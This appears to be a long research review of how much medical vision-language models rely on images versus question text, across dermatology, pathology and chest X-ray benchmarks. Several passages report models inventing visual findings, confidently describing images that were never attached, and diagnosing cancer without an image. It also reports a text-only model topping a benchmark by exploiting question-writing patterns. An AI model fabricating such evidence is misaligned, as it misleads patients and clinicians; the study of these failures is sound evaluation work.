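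| Photographs | Diseases to choose from | MedGemma | MedSigLIP alone | MedGemma, describing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 14 | 16.5 | 24.2 | 31.0 |
| eSkinHealth (West African patients) | 24 | 13.4 | 26.5 | 29.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (a selection) | 20 | 16.7 | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 6 | 46.9 | 55.4 | 62.3 |

Training on skin photographs didn't remove the gap. MedGemma scored 47.3% after fine-tuning on 3,100 labelled photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. A simple classifier trained only on MedSigLIP's output for the same photographs scored 66.3%.

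When MedGemma was wrong, it often answered basal cell carcinoma, including for nearly every case of lupus in Fitzpatrick17k. It still made some use of the photographs, since giving that answer every time would have scored only 7.5%.

The researchers also added a short description of each disease to the list of options, which raised accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k from 16.7% to 24.0%. Generic skin vocabulary of the same length made no difference, and attaching the descriptions to the wrong diseases cut accuracy to 12.7%. MedGemma could evidently match some features in a photograph to words such as "scaly" or "ring", even when it couldn't connect the photograph to the disease's name.

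### Covered lesions and describing before deciding

The researchers covered the lesion in 200 photographs to test whether MedGemma's diagnoses depended on it. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. In one example, it gave the same explanation as for visible lesions. It had also diagnosed basal cell carcinoma in a photograph of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, citing a pearly or waxy lesion that wasn't there. A model can therefore produce the textbook phrase that gives away the diagnosis of the woman with the bump on her nose even when the photograph shows no such bump.

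The 88% probably overstates the problem. The published prompts tell the model to pick the most likely condition from a list with no option such as "cannot tell". A medical student given the same instructions might also have picked a condition.

But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that asked for a description first had no such option either, and with that prompt MedGemma declined to diagnose 72% of the covered lesions, up from 12%. Once the model has written that it can't make out a lesion, it generates the diagnosis from text that includes that statement. Its higher accuracy on uncovered photographs suggests that it didn't simply become reluctant to answer, though it would be useful to check how often it declined on those.

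MedGemma also outperformed its encoder on three of the four datasets in the table when it described the lesion first. Much of the image information was therefore reaching the language model, which failed to use it when answering directly. The researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. On Fitzpatrick17k, the image's share of attention rose from 2.85% to 3.98% when MedGemma described the lesion first. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the extra attention caused the better answers.

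Having a model describe the image before diagnosing doesn't work equally well everywhere. On Derm7pt, it raised a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL from 20.9% to 38.5%, but InternVL3-4B only from 5.7% to 6.2%. GPT-5 lost accuracy on the radiology cases of Yao and colleagues when it had to describe the images first. GPT-5 already reasons before it answers, so the description may only add another chance to make a mistake, and eight scans are harder to describe than one rash. When a patient uploads a skin photograph to AMIE, the system has the model describe the lesion's form, colour and distribution before it continues the consultation.

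Jiang and colleagues likewise blame the models' errors more on poor reading of the photographs than on poor reasoning. Dermatologists rated how much diagnostically relevant detail the models' answers contained. On the hospital photographs, MedGemma's correct answers averaged 4.25 out of 5 and its wrong ones 1.23. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems. An answer that argues for the wrong disease will seldom contain the details that point to the right one, so its rating may be low partly because the diagnosis was wrong.

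### Whether the photograph makes advice safer

A photograph could improve what a model tells a patient to do even if the diagnosis stays the same. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between patients and AI assistants about biopsy-proven skin lesions. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 5. All the images are skin photographs, so the results don't extend to scans or slides.

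The researchers tested four models on 150 scenarios with and without the photograph. Removing the photograph lowered the average safety score by 0.18 points. The drop was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.29 points, and small enough to be due to chance for GPT-5.2 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Without the photograph, the simulated patient still described the lesion's colour, shape and size. The experiment therefore tested what a photograph adds to a lay description, a realistic question for an online service.

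The safety score mainly rewards firm advice to see a doctor and doesn't penalise sending people with harmless spots. An assistant that refers everybody can therefore score well without a photograph, so adding one has less room to improve the score. The researchers left their accuracy score out of this comparison because it mostly measures how well the model describes the lesion. As a result, the experiment doesn't show how much photographs improve diagnosis.

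Removing the patient's medical record lowered the safety score slightly more, by 0.23 points, and left the accuracy score unchanged. But the records were synthetic, and an AI model had chosen each one to suit the patient's true skin condition. A real patient's record might contain nothing relevant to the skin.

### Skin tone

Inflammation that looks red on pale skin can look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A written history that doesn't mention colour gives a model the same information whatever the patient's skin tone. If the model reads photographs of dark skin less well, patients with dark skin therefore gain less from sending a photograph. None of these experiments compared text-only and text-plus-image scores by skin tone, but one measured accuracy from photographs by skin tone.

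In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 656 photographs from the collection that also supplied *IMCBench*. Dermatologists had sorted the patients by Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale from the palest skin to the darkest. Gemini was less accurate on cancers in the two darkest types than in either lighter group. Only 48 photographs showed cancers in those two types. The groups may also have differed in which cancers they contained, so skin tone may not be the only cause.

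Stating the patient's skin type in the prompt didn't improve either model's accuracy, and a badly wrong label may have reduced it. For 97 cancers in the palest and darkest groups, the researchers told the models that the patient belonged to the opposite group, although the photograph showed the patient's actual skin. Their statistics imply that, compared with the prompt without a label, the false label led ChatGPT to drop the correct cancer from its three diagnoses in 10 cases and add it in 2.

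## Pathology slides and questions that can be answered without them

When a dermatologist can't tell whether a growth is cancerous, a pathologist examines a very thin slice of it under a microscope. The slice is mounted on a glass slide and usually stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. The slide often settles the diagnosis, and patients can't describe what it shows, so one would expect a model to do badly without it.

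A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a vision-language model to read at once. Researchers therefore often give the model fields, which are photographs of small areas chosen by an expert. They may instead shrink the whole slide to a thumbnail, in which single cells are too small to see. Specialised models keep more of the detail. *PathoJev* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the slide into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and runs an image encoder on each one. It then lays a 32 by 32 grid over the slide and averages the encoder's output within each grid cell, which leaves about 500 visual tokens for a typical slide.

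Besides the question, the text often gives the organ, the stain and a list of possible answers. Exam-style questions may add the patient's age, symptoms and test results. All of this can help a model answer without the slide. For example, if the text mentions a bone cancer in a 15-year-old, osteosarcoma is a good guess because it is the most common bone cancer at that age.

### Five question sets with and without the picture

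In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, measured how much such clues help. They gave 18 models the questions from five existing pathology tests, once with the picture and once without. Some questions ask for a diagnosis, and others ask about the type of tissue, the shape of the cells or the staining. The table shows the two commercial models' results in percentages and their gains in percentage points.

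| Question set | Chance | GPT-5.4, text only | GPT-5.4, with image | Gain | Gemini 3 Pro, text only | Gemini 3 Pro, with image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMMU | 24.2 | 47.0 | 68.6 | 21.6 | 50.5 | 75.6 | 25.1 |
| Quilt-VQA (yes or no) | 50.0 | 42.5 | 68.2 | 25.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| PathVQA (yes or no) | 50.0 | 47.7 | 71.1 | 23.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 17.8 |
| MedXpertQA (pathology) | 21.3 | 54.5 | 68.9 | 14.4 | 54.4 | 80.0 | 25.6 |
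| OmniMedVQA (pathology) | 24.2 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 17.2 | 56.1 | 71.8 | 15.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 46.9 | 68.1 | 21.2 | 53.5 | 76.0 | 22.5 |

(The averages also include a small version of PathMMU as a sixth set.)

Without the pictures, GPT-5.4 averaged 46.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.5%, well above the 32.2% expected by chance. Adding the pictures clearly helped both models, which achieved 40% (GPT-5.4) and 48% (Gemini) of the improvement still possible.

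Text-only scores also differed by question type, which the averages don't show. On the sets with several answer options, they were roughly twice the chance level or more. On the yes-or-no sets, three of the four were below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the image gain on the yes-or-no sets may therefore come from models refusing to answer, or tending to answer "no", when they have no image.

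### Whether pathology training makes models rely on text

Patho-R1-7B is the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on pathology images and texts. On the small version of PathMMU, this training raised accuracy with pictures from 51.6% to 63.1%, but text-only accuracy rose more, from 30.5% to 47.8%. The gain from adding the picture therefore fell from 21.1 points to 15.3. Zhang and colleagues call this the "domain training illusion", meaning that the model got better at answering pathology questions without making correspondingly better use of the slide.

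The evidence for Patho-R1 is weaker than its name suggests. The general model closed 30% of its headroom and the pathology version 29%. But on the full PathMMU test, the pathology version gained slightly more (18.3 points against 17.7) and closed more of its headroom (33% against 26%).

The case is stronger for PathGen-LLaVA, another pathology model. On the small PathMMU set, it scored 62.6% with the right picture, 51.2% with no picture and 56.3% with an unrelated one, so an unrelated picture produced almost half the gain that the right one did.

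### A filtered test and its odd scores

To address this problem, the group built a new test called PathBind. They pooled 13,139 questions from the five sets, dropped those that several models had answered without the picture, and had pathologists select 1,500 of the rest. They added 600 questions about images from a private teaching atlas, along with a separate exercise in locating findings.

Even after the filtering, GPT-5.4 scored 50.0% and Gemini 54.2% on the 2,100 questions without pictures, well above the 25% expected by chance. With pictures they scored 74.1% and 76.5%. These gains of 24.1 and 22.3 points were close to their gains on the original sets. The open models' gains rose after the filtering, with PathGen-LLaVA's, for example, going from 9.8 to 16.9 points.

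The text-only scores are also hard to reconcile with the filter, which removed every question that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini had answered correctly without the picture. If the models had answered the same way again, they could not both have been right on any remaining question, so their scores could add up to at most 100%. On the 1,500 filtered questions, they add up to about 105%. The expected sum was even lower, nearer 50%, because only about half of the questions that passed this step had been answered correctly by either model. Either the models' answers vary a lot between runs, or the filter and the final test asked the questions differently.

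The most useful part of PathBind for diagnosis is its 120 atlas questions on diagnostic reasoning. GPT-5.4 got 30.8% of them right without the picture and 70.0% with it, and Gemini went from 36.7% to 79.2%. These gains of about 40 points are 57% and 67% of the largest gains possible. The images are private, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. However, GPT-5.4 helped write the questions from the images, which may have favoured features it can detect. Some of the questions also concern grading or staging rather than the name of the disease.

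### Several fields from one lesion

Pathologists look at a slide at low magnification to see how the tissue is organised, then zoom in on the cells. *CaseScope*, from the same hospital as PathBind, imitates this by giving the model two to eight H&E fields, ordered from low to high magnification. Apart from the organ, which is missing in a few cases, the model gets no other information about the patient, such as age or history.

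There are 436 teaching cases and 800 cases from 88 published atlases. For each teaching case, four pathologists independently photographed areas of the same slide and then agreed on the most representative ones. For each atlas case, two language models had to produce the same diagnosis from the caption, and a pathologist then checked it. Nearly half of the atlas cases are series of figures that show one disease but may come from several patients.

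The model must choose among ten diagnoses. A program picks the nine wrong ones from a classification of diseases. It starts with those that pathologists commonly confuse with the right answer, then adds diseases of the same family and organ. For a malignant phyllodes tumour of the breast, for example, the options include cellular fibroadenoma, a harmless growth made of similar tissue.

Choosing wrong options this way makes the test harder, but it can also hint at the answer, because the wrong options cluster around the right one. In one skin case, six of the ten options are moles, freckles and other pigmented spots, including melanoma. Somebody who knew how the program worked could guess that the answer was among those six, and picking one of them at random would be right 17% of the time instead of 10%.

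On the teaching cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time, GPT-5.6-sol 67.4%, and Qwen3.5-9B, the best open model, 50.6%. The researchers asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. Claude was right all ten times in only 61.7% of cases, GPT-5.6-sol in 49.3%, and Qwen3.5-9B in 17.9%. Changes in answers caused by reordering the options can also be mistaken for an effect of the image.

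Pathologists also diagnosed 120 of the cases, first without the options and then with them. The table gives the percentage they got right, averaged over two people in each group, and the models' results on the same cases.

| | No options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Third-year residents | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Attending pathologists | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
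| GPT-5.6-sol | 42.5 | 75.8 |

With options, both models look like third-year residents. Without them, GPT-5.6-sol drops to the level of a first-year resident. It often recognises the right name in a list but can't produce it from the slide. (The automatic marking of the open answers was rather strict, which may account for part of its drop.)

These results can't be used to calculate the image gain for diagnosis, because nobody ran the ten-option questions without any images. The closest experiment removed part of the evidence given to 28 open models. When the models saw only the field with the highest magnification, the share of teaching cases they got right in all ten orders changed by between −7.1 and +2.1 points. Removing the line that named the organ lowered the score of 25 of the 28 models, by up to 9.4 points. On atlas cases with at least three fields, removing the extra fields had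 about as much effect as removing the organ.

### What errors on look-alikes reveal

In 178 of the teaching cases, at least one wrong option is a classic look-alike of the true disease. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, 14.7% of them would be look-alikes. Look-alikes made up 26.6% of the open models' errors and 33% to 45% of the four commercial models' errors.

Their mistakes therefore aren't random. The commercial models made fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors were ones a pathologist might make. This is what we would expect from a model that recognizes the general type of growth but misses the detail that separates two similar diseases.

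But a model could produce the same pattern without the images. Diseases that look alike tend to occur in the same organ, and the text usually names the organ. A model that only ruled out diseases of other organs would also choose look-alikes more often than if its choices were spread evenly. Running the same questions without images would show how much of the pattern comes from the text.

### Judging statements about the slide

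*CaseScope* does have a text-only arm for another task, in which the model judges whether statements about a lesion are true or false. Each of 195 teaching cases has two sets of four statements, one about the arrangement of the tissue and one about the cells. Two statements in each set are true, so guessing gives 50%. In one set for the phyllodes tumour, the true statements describe leaf-like fronds that invade their surroundings, and clefts in crowded supporting tissue. The false ones describe cells in single file, as in lobular carcinoma, and a sharply bounded lump, as in fibroadenoma.

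In the text-only arm, the prompt included a statement that there were no images (guess mode). The table gives results as percentages and gains in percentage points. The last column gives the gain on a similar task that used statements a language model extracted from atlas captions.

| Model | Text only | Text plus images | Image gain | Share of headroom closed | Gain on atlas cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
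| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 10.2 | 60 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80.3 | 92.9 | 12.6 | 64 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.7 | 87.1 | 15.4 | 54 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63.7 | 83.2 | 19.5 | 54 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2 | 81.5 | 16.3 | 47 | 5.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 65.7 | 74.7 | 9.0 | 26 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.1 | 66.5 | 3.4 | 9 | 4.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 51.1 | 51.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.7 |

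Across the 28 open models, the median gain from adding images to the teaching cases was 3.4 points, and one model lost 4.4. Claude Sonnet gained about half as many points as Claude Haiku, but it had less room to improve and gained a slightly larger share of the points available to it.

Sonnet scored 83% without images, even though the statements never name the disease. It probably inferred which statements belonged together. Someone who knows that the sample is from a breast can tell that the statements about fronds and clefts describe the same tumour, while the other two describe different ones.

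The gain shows that the images helped Sonnet identify the disease, but the 93% doesn't prove that it detected each finding. A language model wrote the statements from the diagnosis and textbook criteria, without using the images, and a pathologist reviewed them. A model that recognises a phyllodes tumour from one field can therefore answer the remaining statements from textbook knowledge of the disease.

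Memorisation of the pictures probably doesn't explain the commercial models' results. The teaching images are private and the atlas figures are published, so memorisation should have helped more with the atlas. But on the 347 diseases that appear in both sources, these models did 13 points worse at choosing the diagnosis in the atlas cases.

### One model on eight question sets

*PathoJev* reports the accuracy of one model, PathoJev-9B, on eight question sets with and without the image. The model outputs a probability for each answer option instead of writing a reply. The next table gives the accuracies in percent and shows how much the gain from the image varies between question sets.

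| Question set | Image | Without image | With image | Gain (points) | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA | Whole slide | 58.7 | 65.4 | 6.7 | 16 |
| WSI-Bench | Whole slide | 80.3 | 90.4 | 10.1 | 51 |
| SlideBench-TCGA | Whole slide | 63.9 | 75.9 | 12.0 | 33 |
| PathMMU (small version) | Field | 54.5 | 71.9 | 17.4 | 38 |
| Quilt-VQA | Field | 49.6 | 70.8 | 21.2 | 42 |
| PathVQA | Field | 62.1 | 94.6 | 32.5 | 86 |
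| OmniMedVQA | Field | 39.8 | 75.3 | 35.5 | 59 |
| MedXpertQA | Field | 28.9 | 25.6 | −3.3 | none |

Testing PathoJev only on WSI-VQA would suggest that it hardly needs the slide, while testing it only on OmniMedVQA would suggest that it relies on the image heavily. Apart from MedXpertQA, the three whole-slide sets show the smallest gains from adding the image, partly because many of their questions can be answered from the text alone. On WSI-Bench, the model answers four out of five questions correctly without the slide, so adding the slide could raise its score by only about 20 points. The actual gain is 10.1 points, about half of that.

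Averaging the patches may also hide small features, such as a few cancer cells among normal ones. But accuracy fell on all three whole-slide sets when an early version of the model used a finer, 64-by-64 grid.

The loss on MedXpertQA was 3 of 90 questions. PathoJev-9B scored close to chance with or without the pictures, so the result is weak evidence about whether the pictures are useful. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro gained 14 and 26 points on the same set.

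Results from a larger version of the model, PathoJev-27B, show how misleading a low text-only score can be. With pictures, the smaller version scored 94.6% on PathVQA and the larger one 95.1%. Without them, they scored 62.1% and 86.2%, so the image gain was 32.5 points for the smaller model and 8.9 for the larger. The developers had trained both on other PathVQA questions, and the larger model had evidently learned to predict most of the yes-or-no answers from the wording. Someone who saw only the smaller model's scores would underestimate how much the wording reveals about the answers.

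### The same sentence about two slides

One way around this problem is to show a model slides from two patients and ask whether the same sentence is true of each. "The tumour contains necrosis" (dead tissue), for example, is true of only some breast cancers. A model that sees only the sentence has no basis for answering differently for the two patients, however much it knows about breast cancer or the habits of question writers.

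The developers of PathoJev built such a test, CF-Path, from reports in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection of tumour slides and data. A language model split each report into short statements and wrote a false version of each one. It also checked common statements against other patients' reports, keeping those that a report clearly supported or contradicted. The developers then paired slides of the same cancer type where the same statement was labelled true for one slide and false for the other. The test set has 117,377 such pairs.

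For each slide, PathoJev gives a probability that the statement is true. Let p₊ be the probability for the slide where it is true, and p₋ the probability for the slide where it is false. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which for pairs like these is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_+ > p_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_+ = p_-)$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.70 for the slide with necrosis and 0.60 for the slide without it, the pair counts as a success, although a yes-or-no test would mark the second answer wrong. If it gives both slides the same probability, the pair counts as half a success, so a model that ignores the slides scores 0.5.

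PathoJev-9B scored 0.728, PathoJev-27B scored 0.729, and a text-only control scored 0.511. The researchers standardised the wording before matching the statements, so differences in punctuation or capital letters may explain why the control scored slightly above 0.5. On PathVQA, the two models' image gains differed by more than 23 points, but much of that difference came from how well each could guess from the text, which doesn't help on the matched statements.

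A score of 0.728 still means the model ranked about 27% of slide pairs the wrong way round. Some of those errors may come from the labels, which nobody checked by hand. A report also describes all the tissue the surgeon removed, while a slide shows one thin section of it, so the necrosis in the report may be on a different slide.

### Pairs from the same hospital

Slides can also differ in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the shade of the stain or the make of scanner. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team based mainly at the University of Virginia, therefore pairs slides from the same hospital as well as the same cancer type. The team's test, CleanSlide, has about 149,000 four-option questions on 9,985 TCGA slides. When a model changes its answer between the two slides in a pair, the team counts how often the change goes in the right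 direction. Random changes would be right half the time.

They first ran a simpler experiment, asking 17 models whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes shown on 129 slides. Each model received a blank image, then the whole slide, then only the area an expert had marked as the lesion. Most of the models gave the same answers in all three conditions. The difficulty of finding cancer on a huge slide can't explain this, because in the last condition the expert had already found it.

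The Virginia team also found that existing whole-slide tests overlap heavily with training data. The training part of WSI-Bench includes every test case in WSI-VQA and 92.3% of those in SlideBench-TCGA, so a model trained on WSI-Bench may be tested on patients from its own training data. PathoJev's developers removed overlapping cases from their training data.

Qwen3-32B, a language model that can't accept images, got 41% of CleanSlide questions right, where chance is 25%. The PathBind researchers tried to remove questions that can be answered without the slide, but Zhang and colleagues keep many of them in the full test. They argue that pathologists also start from what is common in a given organ, and that this knowledge is a legitimate part of diagnosis. Keeping these questions is reasonable for predicting how often a model will be right in practice, but not for measuring what the slide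 contributes.

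## Medical benchmarks answered with the images removed

Models can also answer much of an image test without the images in fields other than pathology. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on three medical and three general question sets, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The study came out of Stanford University in March 2026, and other researchers have since adopted its terms and test method. However, some of its measures make models look less dependent on images than its own counts do.

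### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

The Stanford team wrote 200 questions that assume a picture is attached, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without one. One was about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt. Every current model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, replied with confident visual detail more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

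The models invented the details they described. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide they had not been given, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the textbook features of its tissue.

Models tend to invent disease when a medical image is missing. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, 200 times each, with prompts that said an image was attached when none was. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the diseases together outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, since people seldom ask for a diagnosis of a mole that worries nobody. Still, a patient whose photograph fails to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

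*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used extra training to make ten base models less likely to answer questions when the image was blank or unrelated. The rate of such answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and the trained models no longer described blank images. Most of their remaining errors came when the image was a real scan of the right kind but taken from another question. The training also made the models refuse some questions whose image was fine.

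Simply offering "I don't know" as an option works less well. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave MedGemma that option and added increasing noise or blur to images it had diagnosed correctly. When its confident correct answers had become no more common than if it had always given the most frequent answer, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage. Some of those images may still have been legible. Ovis, a general-purpose model, instead chose "I don't know" for every one of 2,930 undamaged photographs of the retina.

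### The mirage score and chance

To express how much of a model's accuracy survives without the images, Asadi and colleagues divide one accuracy by the other:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{A(\text{text})}{A(\text{text+image})}$$

This ratio does not correct for guessing. Suppose a model answers 50% of yes-or-no questions correctly without the images and 70% with them. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, although it does no better than guessing without the images. A model that guessed at random both with and without the images would have a mirage score of about 100%. This matters here because VQA-RAD, one of the three medical sets, consists of yes-or-no questions in this experiment.

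Subtracting the chance level c from both accuracies corrects this:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{A(\text{text}) - c}{A(\text{text+image}) - c}$$

In the example, the corrected score is 0/20, or zero.

The next table shows the results of both versions for the two medical sets for which the team published counts. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 difficult questions with clinical images, of which 1,199 ask for a diagnosis. MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, mostly from biological research. Each question in both sets has five options, so random guessing would score 20% on average. Gains are in percentage points, and all other figures in the table are percentages.

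| Question set and model | Text only | Text plus image | Image gain | Share of headroom closed | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 | 39 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 | 33 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 | 64 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 | 32 | 71 | 57 |
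| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 18.6 | 34 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 36.7 | 54 | 47 | 25 |

Asadi and colleagues state that in every pairing of model and question set, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The third version of their paper repeats this claim, but its counts include two exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) correctly without images and gained 39.9 percentage points with them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Perhaps the counts come from a different run than the charts. If the counts are right, the claim is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that scored highest with images.

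The claim would be weak even if it held everywhere, because random guessing would earn 20 points of each text-only score. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 scored 24 points above that with the text alone, and adding the images raised its score by nearly 22 more.

Gemini 3 Pro's large gains from images should also be read with some caution. Its text-only scores are well below those of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may have declined to answer more often when the images were missing. But such refusals can't explain its 12-point lead over the older model on MedXpertQA-MM with the images attached.

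### Mirage mode and guess mode

All the text-only scores in that table come from mirage mode, in which the prompt still refers to an image and the model isn't told that it is missing. The team also ran GPT-5.1 in guess mode, which used the same prompt but added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Its accuracy was lower than in mirage mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, a general test of college subjects. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in guess mode for 5.

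Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model may work in two different ways. When it treats its answer as a guess, it uses only the obvious clues, and when it assumes an image is present, it also uses hidden patterns in how people write such questions. That is possible, and describing the missing image might itself help the model answer. A model that reports a mass in the lung of a smoker who is losing weight has described a typical image for that history, and the typical image usually goes with the right answer.

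But the two prompts differ in more than whether they tell the model the image is missing. Guess mode also asks for a reason, and it gives the model contradictory instructions, first to answer from the image and then to answer without it. Asking for a reason in mirage mode as well would remove one of these differences. The comparison also covers only one model.

Naming the question set in the prompt was also enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. All the prompts named the set, for instance by telling the model that it was answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset, but a doctor's prompt would not. The team suspects that models have learned patterns in public datasets during training, along with some leaked test questions.

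Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, hypothesise that answers in mirage mode have two separate causes. Sometimes the text reveals the answer, and sometimes the model builds a false picture internally and reasons from that. Rewriting the questions would remove only the first cause. Their evidence is indirect. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same reply with and without the image, and found that simple classifiers could recognise such answers from the model's internal activity. Hao and Floresca object that the two replies can also agree by chance.

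They also offer a measure for single questions, the Prior Harnessing Index. It compares how probable the model finds the correct answer, without an image, after the real question and after an empty one such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{empty question})$$

If the real question raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the index is log 2, or about 0.69. In the version that Hao and Floresca used, both prompts contain the answer options, so a clue in the options raises both probabilities and largely cancels out. A question that anyone could answer from its options alone might therefore have an index near zero.

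### A text-only model at the top of a chest X-ray test

The way a whole set of questions was produced can also leave clues to the answers. To test how much such clues help, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On new questions from the same source, it beat all the leading vision-language models in their comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

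The questions came from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to turn radiology reports into nearly 700,000 questions with four options each. Working only from the reports, GPT-4o took the right option from what the radiologist had written and made up the wrong ones. A model given enough examples can learn to tell the right option from the made-up ones.

A model can also learn what reports usually contain. If heart size is normal in nine out of ten reports, a model that always picks "normal heart size" will be right about 90% of the time. More than a third of the questions concern findings that are absent, and radiologists tend to rule out the same few things in every report. Phi-3.5, a small vision-language model, got 79.5% of the questions about absent findings right but only 36.4% of the questions about findings that are present.

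Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions, and Pal and colleagues rejected questions that tested only recall. But the checks they describe don't include running a model without the X-ray, which would have exposed the problem.

The comparison reflects less badly on radiologists than it seems to. The three people tested were residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered about 200 questions and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Unlike the text-only model, they hadn't first studied 100,000 solved questions from the same source. The model was like a student who has memorised the style of past papers, and its score is no evidence that it could help anyone read an X-ray.

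The test can't support what Pal and colleagues concluded from it, because a model can outscore the residents without seeing the X-rays. MedGemma scored 83.8% on the residents' questions, with 13 more correct answers than the best resident, and they called this the first time that AI had consistently exceeded experts at interpreting chest X-rays. MedGemma may still have read the X-rays well. Running it without them would have shown how much of its score depended on them.

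### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing question sets with a filter called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole set in mirage mode.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only guesser on the removed questions and any training set, and remove what it gets right too.
4. Test the models with images on the questions that are left.

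When applied to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without the optional guesser, the filter removed 74% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of those in MicroVQA.

Luck alone would remove a great many questions. Take 1,000 questions with five options whose text contains no clue at all, and let three models guess independently. One model gets 200 right. Another gets a fifth of the remaining 800, which is 160, and the last gets a fifth of the remaining 640, which is 128. The filter removes 488 perfectly good questions:

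$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

Adding more models makes this worse. By contrast, Yao and colleagues removed only the radiology cases that all four of their text-only models got right. Four independent guessers would all be right by luck on 0.16% of questions.

Luck seems to have mattered on MicroVQA. The filter removed 802 questions, close to the 823 expected if the three models' successes were entirely unrelated. If some questions gave the answer away and the rest didn't, the models should mostly have been right on the same ones, and the filter would have removed little more than the 468 that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right. The models seem to have used the text to narrow the five options down a little and then picked one, often not the same one.

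The questions that survive are also no longer neutral. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA with the images attached, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter explains how that can happen. GPT-5.1 had answered all 240 remaining questions wrongly from the text, because otherwise the filter would have removed them. If it couldn't read the image, repeated its earlier answer half the time and otherwise picked among the other four options, it would score only 12.5%. So 20% is no longer the right chance level. (A score this low could also be bad luck, since 37 correct answers against an expected 48 would happen about once in 20 tries.)

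B-Clean also discards much of the evidence that images help, because one model may need the image to answer a question that another guessed correctly without it. GPT-5.1 got about 185 more MicroVQA questions right with the images than without. Assuming that the scores before and after filtering come from the same run, only 37 of those extra correct answers are on the filtered set, so the net gain on the discarded questions was about 148, or 80% of the total. On MedXpertQA-MM, about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's gain came from discarded questions.

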